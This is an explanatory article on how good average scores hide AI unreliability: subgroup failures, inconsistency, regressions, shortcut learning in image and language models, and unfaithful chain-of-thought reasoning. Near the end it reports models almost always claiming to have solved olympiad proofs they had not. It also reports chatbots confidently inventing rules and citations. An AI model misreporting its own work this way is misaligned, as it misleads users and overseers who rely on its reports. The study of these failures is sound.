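# Hidden unreliability in AI systems that perform well on average

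## What can a good average score hide?

An AI system is reliable when it does its job dependably under the conditions in which people use it. Its unreliability is hidden when it does well on average, sometimes for months, but still fails on one kind of input, on one attempt in ten, or after an update, and nothing in the output marks the failure. This is harder to deal with than the obvious unreliability that is often seen when a program crashes or half of its answers are nonsense.

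Quality is most often measured by the average score, which is the share of test items a system gets right, with every item counted equally. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets a stricter standard for reliability, defining something as reliable if it does what is required without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions. CSET, a technology-policy institute at Georgetown University, uses that definition in its account of a Stanford study of reliability measures. An average score covers one period and one set of conditions, and combines all the results from them into a single number.

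### What a test score promises

Developers build most current AI systems with machine learning, which means they fit a model to examples, called training data, instead of writing out rules. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) treats each training example as an instance, such as an email, paired with a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn by predicting the next word in unlabelled text.

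A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold back part of the data, called held-out test data, and grade the finished model on that. This precaution easily goes wrong. Google's *Datasets*, a unit of the company's machine-learning course, describes a spam filter with 99% precision (99 of every 100 emails it flags are spam) on both training and test data. The test score was that high because copies of the same spam emails were in both sets, so the test partly measured memorisation. Test sets also become less reliable with reuse, because each time developers use the results to choose between versions, they fit the model a little more closely to the quirks of those particular items.

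A clean test set gives a fairly strong guarantee, which *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent draws. If a test has n items, the probability that the average score differs from the system's true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). A score on 1,000 items is therefore within 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, and a score on 10,000 items is within 1.4 points. The bound requires no knowledge of how the model works.

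It does require that the test items be drawn independently from the same source as the inputs the model will later receive. "True accuracy" in the formula means accuracy over that source only. Data from the same source as the training and test data are in-distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives the example of medical records from patients of the same demographic, in the same hospital, under the same protocol. Data that differ systematically are out-of-distribution, and a difference between the test data and the data the model receives in use is a distribution shift. These differences vary in size. For a model that looks for tumours in scans, CSET's account describes images from another hospital's machines as fairly close to the training data, and a type of tumour absent from that data as much further from it.

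The condition does not always hold, because populations change over time and with place and social context, as Hardt and Recht concede. Their example is drawing a random sample of spoken English sentences. Nobody can draw a random sample of next year's questions to a chatbot. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay on standard public tests from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the two are similar. Rankings carried over surprisingly well for the image classifiers of the 2010s, so those tests were better evidence of which model was more accurate than of how accurate either one was. Test scores are weaker evidence for language models trained on huge crawls of the web, because an outside tester cannot tell whether the training data included similar questions.

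A system that does well when tested alone can do worse when people use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study, found that language models working alone handled medical scenarios very well. Members of the public who used the same models judged the urgency of a case no better than a control group, and were worse at naming the relevant conditions. They gave the models incomplete descriptions, and the models' correct suggestions often didn't get across to them.

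### The same system at 95% and at 81%

A shift can be just a change in the mix of inputs, without any new kinds. Suppose a developer tests a system on 10,000 cases, 9,500 of a common kind and 500 of a rare kind. The system is right on 97% of the common cases and 57% of the rare ones. Later, a customer uses it where the rare kind makes up 40% of cases.

| | Common cases right | Rare cases right | Average score |
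|---|---|---|---|
| In the test (5% rare) | 9,215 of 9,500 | 285 of 500 | 95% |
| In use (40% rare) | 5,820 of 6,000 | 2,280 of 4,000 | 81% |

The system is identical in both rows. The rare cases form a subgroup, a definable part of the inputs whose accuracy can differ from the average. In the test, they made up 5% of the items but accounted for 43% of the errors (215 of 500). A developer judged by the average can even benefit from neglecting them. If an update raises accuracy to 98% on common cases but lowers it to 47% on rare ones, the average rises to 95.45%. Spot checks would probably miss the problem because 200 random cases contain about ten rare ones, and about four wrong answers among those ten do not look like a pattern.

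Early evidence came from medical imaging, where Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that nobody had identified in the data. The causes included rarity, poor labels and subtle visual features. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) therefore recommends that developers test each relevant subset separately, such as by patient group and by scanner. It also notes that predicting which subsets are at risk requires extensive knowledge of how the system will be used.

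A system can also have high accuracy in a subgroup that it serves badly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports an accuracy of 89% for men with a high body-mass index, but a sensitivity of 10%, give or take ten points. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the finding whom the system correctly identifies, so it missed roughly nine in ten of them. Accuracy was still high because most patients in the group did not have the finding, so a system that nearly always answers "no" would usually be right.

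Chatbots show the same unevenness. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives consumers health advice. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 written patient cases, each in 16 variants. This was a stress test, so the cases were designed to probe suspected weak spots and were not a random sample of ordinary ones. Where only one level of urgency was correct, the advice was right in 93.0% of semi-urgent cases and 76.9% of urgent ones, but in only 48.4% of emergencies and 35.2% of cases that needed no doctor. The average was 66%. On a test with nine semi-urgent cases for every emergency, the same system would have scored about 89%.

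The 48.4% is also an average, covering two medical situations with 32 responses each. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 5 of the 32 responses about a diabetic emergency and 28 of the 32 about an asthma attack. It did so in none of 128 further responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke. Two situations are too few to estimate a failure rate for emergencies in general, but they suggest that average accuracy on emergencies is a poor guide to accuracy on any particular one.

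In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) divided 150 questions about breathing problems equally among low, moderate and high risk, because a model can earn a high overall score on routine questions alone. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of all answers and 8.0% of answers to high-risk questions. Grok 4.1 did so in 13.3% and 22.0%, respectively. The overall rates are lower partly because they include cases that should be managed at home, for which no answer can recommend too little urgency.

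In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) measured how evenly language models perform across the subject areas within 19 general tests. Evenness varied widely from test to test, and tests with uneven performance were more likely to overstate a model's general competence.

### Two systems at 90%

Scoring subgroups of inputs separately still doesn't show whether a system's results change when it repeats a task. Suppose two systems both average 90% on 100 tasks. One is always right on 90 tasks and always wrong on the other ten, while the other is right nine times in ten on every task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two patterns.

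A user can learn where the predictable system fails. After a few weeks she might notice that it gets invoices in foreign currencies wrong, so she does those by hand and gets correct results on everything she leaves to the system. With the erratic system, any output may be wrong, so she must either check them all or accept that a five-step job will come out entirely right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵, if each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent).

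One advantage of the erratic system is that a second try usually works. On the same assumption, at least one of five attempts succeeds on practically every task, whereas the predictable system never completes more than 90 of the 100. This helps when the user can recognise a right answer, as with program code that can be tested. The predictable system's advantage also depends on somebody discovering which ten tasks it fails. If its wrong answers look right, a user who asks again gets the same wrong answer and can easily mistake the agreement for confirmation.

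Real systems fall between these extremes, and nearly equal averages can hide different mixtures. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave more than twenty language models the same questions in several equivalent wordings. They found 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points of each other. In about half of these pairs, the model that did better when one correct answer in five wordings was enough did worse when all five had to be correct. Most of these reversals were small, and the gap exceeded two points in both directions in only 11 pairs. The largest reversal was between two small models from Meta, Llama 3 8B and its successor Llama 3.1 8B, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their averages differed by at most 0.1 points, but the older model scored 10.0 points higher when all five answers had to be correct and 9.3 points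 lower when one was enough.

### Four ways to be misled

A good average score can hide answers that are right for the wrong reasons. For example, an email program might mark urgent messages correctly for a year by relying on the name of the manager who sends nearly all of them, then start making mistakes when that manager leaves. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. It predicts the right answer in the training and test data but isn't what makes the answer right. Faulty reasoning can also lead to correct answers, as when two errors in a chatbot's arithmetic cancel out. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure.

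A good average score can also hide failures on inputs that differ from the test data. For example, an office might test a receipt scanner on printed receipts, then get wrong totals when staff start uploading photos of handwritten ones.

A good average score can also hide misplaced confidence. A customer-service chatbot states real and invented refund rules in the same assured tone, so the customer can't tell when to check. Pan and colleagues cite Air Canada's chatbot, which gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. They also cite a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to works that do not exist and an invented court quotation. If stated confidence matched observed accuracy, a property called calibration, users could tell safe answers from doubtful ones.

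Finally, an update can break what used to work, which engineers call a regression. For example, a phone's dictation may improve overall but start to misspell a colleague's name that it had spelled correctly for a year. The name is a negative flip, an input that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Averages show this poorly because gains offset losses. When Faghih and colleagues switched on the built-in reasoning mode of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, average accuracy on the general-knowledge test fell by only 3.0 points. But the models got more wordings right than before on 25% of the questions, and fewer right on 32%.

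The four problems overlap, since a shortcut usually causes errors when the inputs shift, but they still need separate tests. CSET describes a Stanford study of more than 500 image-recognition models, in which almost every change in training improved one measure of reliability and left the others roughly unchanged. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on other data.

Deliberate attacks, in which someone crafts an input to make a system fail, are a matter of security, not reliability in this sense. Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction and study natural variation and incidental faults, such as a reworded request or a server that does not respond.

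### Why nobody notices

A failure stays hidden when the system gives no error message, the output is plausible and no one checks it. Pan and colleagues describe such a case. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. The search works, the text is fluent and the instructions were once correct, so no single component appears to have failed.

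Checking is the feature that users control most directly. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper*, a plain-language post about their research, that a coding assistant or search tool doesn't need to be as reliable as a system that works unattended, because someone reviews its output. But the reviewer needs an independent way to tell whether the output is right. The technician also read the procedure, and only comparing it with the current manual would have exposed the mistake.

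## How do models learn to be right for the wrong reasons?

Comparing a model's outputs with the correct answers catches errors but not shortcuts, because a shortcut produces correct answers as long as it works. Models pick up shortcuts because of how they are trained.

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. During training, it receives an example and computes a probability for each label. A formula called the loss function measures the gap between those probabilities and the correct label. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, and repeats the process with more examples. This process doesn't take into account why a label is correct, so a shadow on a lung and a sticker in the corner of the X-ray both matter only to the extent that they help predict the label.

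Models tend to learn simple cues first, and some arithmetic shows one reason. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, adds up weighted cues and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose each cue has the value +1 or −1 and all weights start at zero. The first adjustment to a cue's weight is then proportional to (2a − 1)/2, where a is the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label. This is 0.45 for a sticker that agrees 95% of the time and 0.10 for a faint texture in the lung that agrees 60% of the time, so the texture's weight grows less than a quarter as fast. The texture then falls further behind, because each example's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. Once the sticker's weight has grown enough to cut that probability from 50% to 5%, the example has a tenth of its original effect on every weight, including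 the texture's.

A deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of such sums, can also detect the sticker more easily than pneumonia, because the sticker is one fixed pattern while pneumonia requires the network to combine many faint signs. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) adds that developers often shrink X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels, which removes useful medical detail and can make a model rely more on irrelevant cues.

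A held-out test from the same source doesn't reveal which cue the model used. If the sticker agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of the training images, it also agrees in about 95% of the test images, so a model that relies on the sticker can still score well.

### A scanner mark that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, and the scanner prints a small mark on each image. The presence or absence of the mark matches the diagnosis 95% of the time. A developer compares two classifiers on 1,000 of the hospital's images, half of them from patients with the disease. One classifier uses only the mark, and the other uses only the lungs and is right 85% of the time. A second hospital then installs both classifiers. It uses portable scanners in every department, so the mark matches the diagnosis only half the time there.

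| | Mark classifier right | Lung classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital (mark agrees 95%) | 950 of 1,000 | 850 of 1,000 |
| Second hospital (mark agrees 50%) | 500 of 1,000 | 850 of 1,000 |

On the first hospital's test, the developer would choose the mark classifier, which scores ten points higher. At the second hospital, it does no better than chance. Even at the first hospital, its 50 errors follow a pattern, because it is wrong about every ill patient who walked to the ordinary scanner and every healthy patient who had a portable scan.

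Giving one classifier both cues doesn't solve the problem. At the first hospital, the mark indicates the correct diagnosis 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1), and the lungs do so 85% of the time (about 5.7 to 1). If the two cues err independently, the odds are about 3.4 to 1 that the mark is right when they disagree. The most accurate classifier for that hospital therefore makes the same diagnoses as the mark classifier. More data from that hospital would not change this.

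*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) uses the term "structural failure" for cases where the most accurate model for the training data has to use the wrong cue. The paper cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have relied on information missing from the photograph, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse.

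### Fifty models with the same score

In many tasks, a model can score just as well without the shortcut, because the image contains enough information to find the answer properly. Chance details of training then determine which kind of model the developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores that behave differently on other data.

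"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses a standard epidemic model to show how models that fit the same data equally well can make different predictions. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so both fit the early data equally well. But in the model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% in the first case and under 5% in the second.

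D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies images, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. On the ordinary test, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When the same photographs were heavily pixelated, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Scores on the ordinary test gave little indication of which copies would do best on the pixelated photographs. The seed mattered much less when the brightness was changed, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

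Pairs of copies also gave different answers on an average of 16% of the ordinary test photographs, although their scores were practically equal. A larger model that was first trained on a much bigger collection of images showed the same pattern. Its 30 copies averaged 86.2% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, which rose to 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

Pixelation shows that the copies differ, but not that any of them uses a shortcut. An experiment on language provides more direct evidence. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from Google, to rate how similar two sentences are. They measured whether each version rated "a woman is walking" as closer than "a man is walking" to a sentence about someone in a given profession, such as a doctor. The correlation between this preference and the actual share of women in each profession ranged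 from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. All versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. The seed therefore affected how strongly a version relied on gender, and this difference wasn't visible in the test scores. A developer may be able to choose a version that relies less on a shortcut without losing accuracy.

### From a horse to chest X-rays

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of research on shortcuts, recounts the well-known case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. Careful examination showed that Hans relied on a shortcut, the subtle facial expressions of the people questioning him, and couldn't answer when he couldn't see their faces.

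*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers, a deep neural network and one built on an older technique called Fisher vectors, using a public set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy, but the Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on a small tag naming the picture's source, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs and which nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

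Shortcuts in medicine can be harder to see. Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the US National Institutes of Health, and kept images from a third, in Indiana, for an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on images from both systems scored 0.931 on new images from those systems, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

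The same model had an AUC of only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's, so recognising the hospital helped greatly in ranking patients. Ranking them by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A separate network correctly identified which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions were also enough on their own.

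Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of this shortcut. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients in which 5% had pneumonia overall, but divided the cases differently between the two hospital systems.

| Patients with pneumonia in the training data | AUC on new images from the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

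The stronger shortcut raised the ordinary test score and lowered the outside score. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The model trained on the full data from both systems did at least as well in Indiana as the models trained on either system alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, so it had probably also learned something about lungs.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so a model could learn the shortcut of identifying the source, which predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this setup with 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 images without COVID-19 from the NIH. Their models lost half of their predictive performance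 on images from Spanish hospitals. Smaller models had the same problem, as did models trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original collection, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues also took one COVID-19-positive image and one negative image and swapped the markers that show left and right. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided its odds for the positive image by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. A year into the pandemic, a systematic review found a lack of clinically viable imaging models for the disease, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

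Shortcuts in text can be as simple as matching words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by checking that the main words of the second sentence appear in the first. Word matching gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

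In a standard training set for this task, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that supported the word-matching rule and only 261 that contradicted it. About half of those 261 contained a negation such as "not" in the first sentence only, so a model could get them right with a second shortcut, treating negation as a sign of contradiction. The researchers built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs, to distinguish real understanding from word matching and two related rules. The rules give the wrong answer for half of the pairs.

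All four models tested did well on the ordinary test, including BERT, which was then among the best available. They were also almost always right on the HANS pairs where the rules work. On the pairs where the rules fail, the models were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. Most of them would have averaged close to 50% over all of HANS, which would have looked like guessing. Separating the two halves showed that the models were applying a rule consistently. Their training data was probably a large part of the cause, since other research had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, and adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced the failures.

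### Medical questions without the picture

Newer models learn from far more data, but they can still rely on the wrong information to answer a question. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combined text with one or more images, such as a scan or a photograph of skin. When the researchers removed the images, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA ones.

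These small drops don't prove that GPT-5 used a shortcut, because the text often describes the patient's symptoms and history. Doctors who reviewed the JAMA questions judged that most could be answered from the text. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Some simply asked for the diagnosis. Guessing among the five options would score about 20%. Without the images, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 each scored 37.7%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.1%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is arguably the better response.

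Replacing the wrong answer options with irrelevant ones from other questions showed where the extra correct answers came from. With the image, this made the questions easier, and GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9% when all four wrong options were replaced. Without the image, its accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, exactly what guessing would give. GPT-5 had therefore been using information from the original set of options. It may have learned which diagnoses tend to be correct when they appear alongside certain others, or memorised some of the questions, many of which are public online.

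GPT-5 did make use of images when it had them. Its accuracy on the 175 questions was 37.7% without the images and 66.3% with them. In a further test on 40 questions, Gu and colleagues swapped each image for one that supported a different option and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. Both models still scored well above chance, so they often followed the new image. The results suggest that the models used both the images and shortcuts, and that their original scores overstated how well they could read images.

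Newer evidence of shortcut learning is weaker. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max by changing how medical cases were written. Adding emotional language reduced GPT-5's score on the study's performance index from 6.53 to 3.98, the largest drop among the four. In a test with contradictory information, GPT-5 was the only model to abandon a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases. But all four models changed their judgement of urgency in only about 5% of cases. These results show that the way a case is written can affect the answer, but establishing a shortcut would require evidence that emotional wording predicted particular answers in the training data.

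### How to find a shortcut

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on a suspected cue is to remove or add the cue and see whether the answer changes. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a score for this. Suppose a hospital tag usually appears on X-rays of children. The researchers take untagged X-rays that the model doesn't classify as children's, add the tag, and measure the share that the model now classifies as children's. They treated a model as relying on the cue if this share was above 85%, and as not relying on it if the share was below 10%. Because any edit can disturb an image, a careful test also needs a comparison, like the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped.

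For text, the equivalent is a pair of examples that differ in one feature, such as two sentences that are identical except that one says "man" and the other says "woman". A model has a problem if its answer changes when the feature should not matter, or stays the same when the feature should matter, as when two people swap roles in a HANS sentence.

Developers can also test the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detector models that each look for one kind of irrelevant difference between positive and negative X-rays. If a detector separates the two groups better than chance, other models can use the same difference. The paper reports usable differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

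All of these tests require someone to suspect a particular cue. Heat maps, which colour the pixels that most influenced an answer, can suggest one. Lapuschkin and colleagues made theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output score for a category, such as "horse", among the units in the previous layer, then the layer before that, and so on back to the pixels. The pixels' shares add up to the original score, so a bright patch over a source tag means the tag contributed a large part of the score.

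Nobody can inspect thousands of heat maps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program to sort them into clusters of similar maps. For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse maps fell into four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. Clustering also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound in the horse test. Software had added borders to make the pictures square, and in aeroplane pictures these borders were mostly plain blue. The network used the borders to recognise aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when they looked through the heat maps themselves.

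Adebayo and colleagues tested how well such explanations work when nobody knows what to look for. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They applied three kinds of explanation: heat maps, measures of how much a chosen concept affects the output, and lists of the training examples that most influenced an answer. Heat maps and concept measures could confirm a visible cue, such as the tag, if the user already suspected it. They worked less well for the blur, and no method reliably revealed a shortcut that the user did not suspect. Heat maps could also highlight a cue that the model didn't use.

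Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, none of the explanations helped participants detect the faulty models. With a warning, only the concept measure helped, and only for visible cues.

The discovery of the aeroplane borders, which seems to conflict with this, was made under different conditions. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined pictures that contained the borders, and clustering grouped many heat maps with the same odd feature. One of Adebayo and colleagues' tests used only images without the cue, where a heat map has nothing unusual to highlight. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which evaluates explanations in a different way, also argues that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts. Suspicious heat maps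 are therefore a good reason to remove the cue and test again, though finding none is only weak evidence that a model has no shortcut.

### Is a shortcut harmless while it works?

A shortcut arguably does no harm while its correlation holds. A hospital that uses a classifier only on its own patients may care more about correct diagnoses than about how the model reaches them. In the scanner example, replacing the mark classifier with the lung classifier would add 100 errors per 1,000 patients at the first hospital. Doctors also use background information, such as how common a disease is among the patients they see.

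The reply is reasonable when the cue is stable, someone checks that it stays stable, and the errors are acceptable. But the hospital can only check a cue it knows about, and testing the model on data from other hospitals may not reveal it. DeGrave and colleagues found that neural networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays, including those from new hospitals. If one sex had COVID-19 more often everywhere, a model could use sex to predict COVID-19 and pass an outside test without detecting the disease.

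A model can also be useless even when the correlation it relies on holds everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse, because the tube is easier to see. It would score well at any hospital whose images include treated patients. In an emergency department, however, it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they don't have a tube yet.

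Using the model can itself break the correlation. The ink on the skin photographs was there because a doctor had already examined the lesion and judged it cancerous. If a clinic uses the classifier before that examination, there is no ink, and the classifier loses the cue it relied on.

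## When a language model's answer is right, is its reasoning right too?

A classifier gives only an answer, so researchers have to edit its input to find out which cue it used. Language models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a chain of thought, and anyone can read those steps. When the answer is correct, we can still ask whether the steps are valid (each one is true and follows from what came before) and whether they are faithful (they reflect what actually produced the answer).

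If a model copies its answer from a leaked answer key and then writes a correct derivation, its steps are valid but not faithful, because they don't show how it got the answer. A model can also apply a wrong formula and reach the right number by chance. If it writes that formula down, its steps are faithful but not valid.

### Two errors that cancel

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, gives an example of a correct answer reached through invalid steps. Asked for 15% of 80, a model multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gives the product as 12. The answer is correct only because two errors cancel. The model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, not 12. If it repeated only the first error when asked for 15% of 200, it would answer 40 instead of 30.

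Outcome grading compares only the final answer with the answer key, so it gives this solution full marks. Process grading checks every step and would mark both steps wrong. Most tests use outcome grading because a program can easily compare two numbers, while checking a derivation takes an expert or another model.

Developers also train models on final answers. In a common method, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely, including any wrong steps. This training still tends to favour sound methods, because they reach the right answer more often. The tendency is weakest when there are few possible answers. On true-or-false questions, a model that guesses is right about half the time, so training rewards guessing more than admitting ignorance.

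### How often are the steps wrong?

Advani collected 10,734 written solutions, or traces, from three small open models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The questions came from public collections of school maths problems, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. Three other language models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) graded each step as right (1 point), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and each step received the majority grade.

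A trace's integrity score is the average of its step scores, and Advani counted a trace as flawed if it scored below 0.8. With one wrong step, a four-step solution scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, but a five-step solution scores 0.8 and passes. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best compromise between missing flaws and raising false alarms.

By this measure, 50.2% of Mistral's correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55.2% of Llama's and 69.3% of Qwen's. Giving the models the relevant source text raised their integrity scores on the maths and fact-combining questions. Asking them to criticise their own work usually lowered the scores slightly.

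The figures depend heavily on the judges. Advani checked 500 steps and found that the three judges agreed well above chance, but judges with the same bias would also agree. Hand grading suggests that one of the same models reaches right answers through flawed steps less often. For *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), trained students checked Llama 3 8B's solutions to 300 problems from the same maths collection, rewritten as multiple-choice questions. The students accepted a solution only if every step was right, which is stricter than Advani's threshold, and they accepted 81%. The model chose the right option 67% of the time. If all the rejected solutions had ended in a right answer, at most 29% of the right answers would have had flawed steps, compared with Advani's figure of 59.2% for this model on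 these problems. The question formats differed and students can miss errors, but the model judges may well have marked some sound steps as wrong.

The figures may not apply to frontier models either, because larger models make fewer arithmetic errors and follow long arguments better. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, tested six larger models on questions about history, politics and general facts. They cut the final answer off each trace and had another model work out which answer the remaining steps supported. The steps failed to support the model's own answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of cases in English and 8.5% to 13.3% in Korean.

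This standard is easier to meet than Advani's, because steps that contain a false claim can still support the answer. The judge was also imprecise, choosing the same answer as human annotators in 15 of the 24 cases (62.5%) where Ovalle and colleagues compared them.

### From olympiad answers to olympiad proofs

By early 2025, language models did about as well as top human competitors in math contests that ask only for a number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs and so test the reasoning itself. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts graded each solution out of 7 points. The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 of 42 points, or 30%. Seven of the eleven scored below 5%.

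Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed that they had. The notable exceptions were two attempts by OpenAI's o3. Most of the errors were gaps or mistakes in logic. Models also dismissed crucial steps as "trivial" or assumed that a pattern in small cases held for all cases, a shortcut that often works when only the final number counts.

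QwQ, an open model from Alibaba, correctly worked out that the solutions to one problem were every even number, but then rejected this result and answered "2". The error came from a tendency to give a single boxed answer, a tendency that Petrov and colleagues attribute to training on final answers.

Newer models do far better on proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the team behind MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO, which requires proofs. The model scored 97% on two contests that ask only for final answers, so its gap between answers and proofs had practically closed at this level. The gap remained wide for some other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 47.0% on the USAMO proofs.

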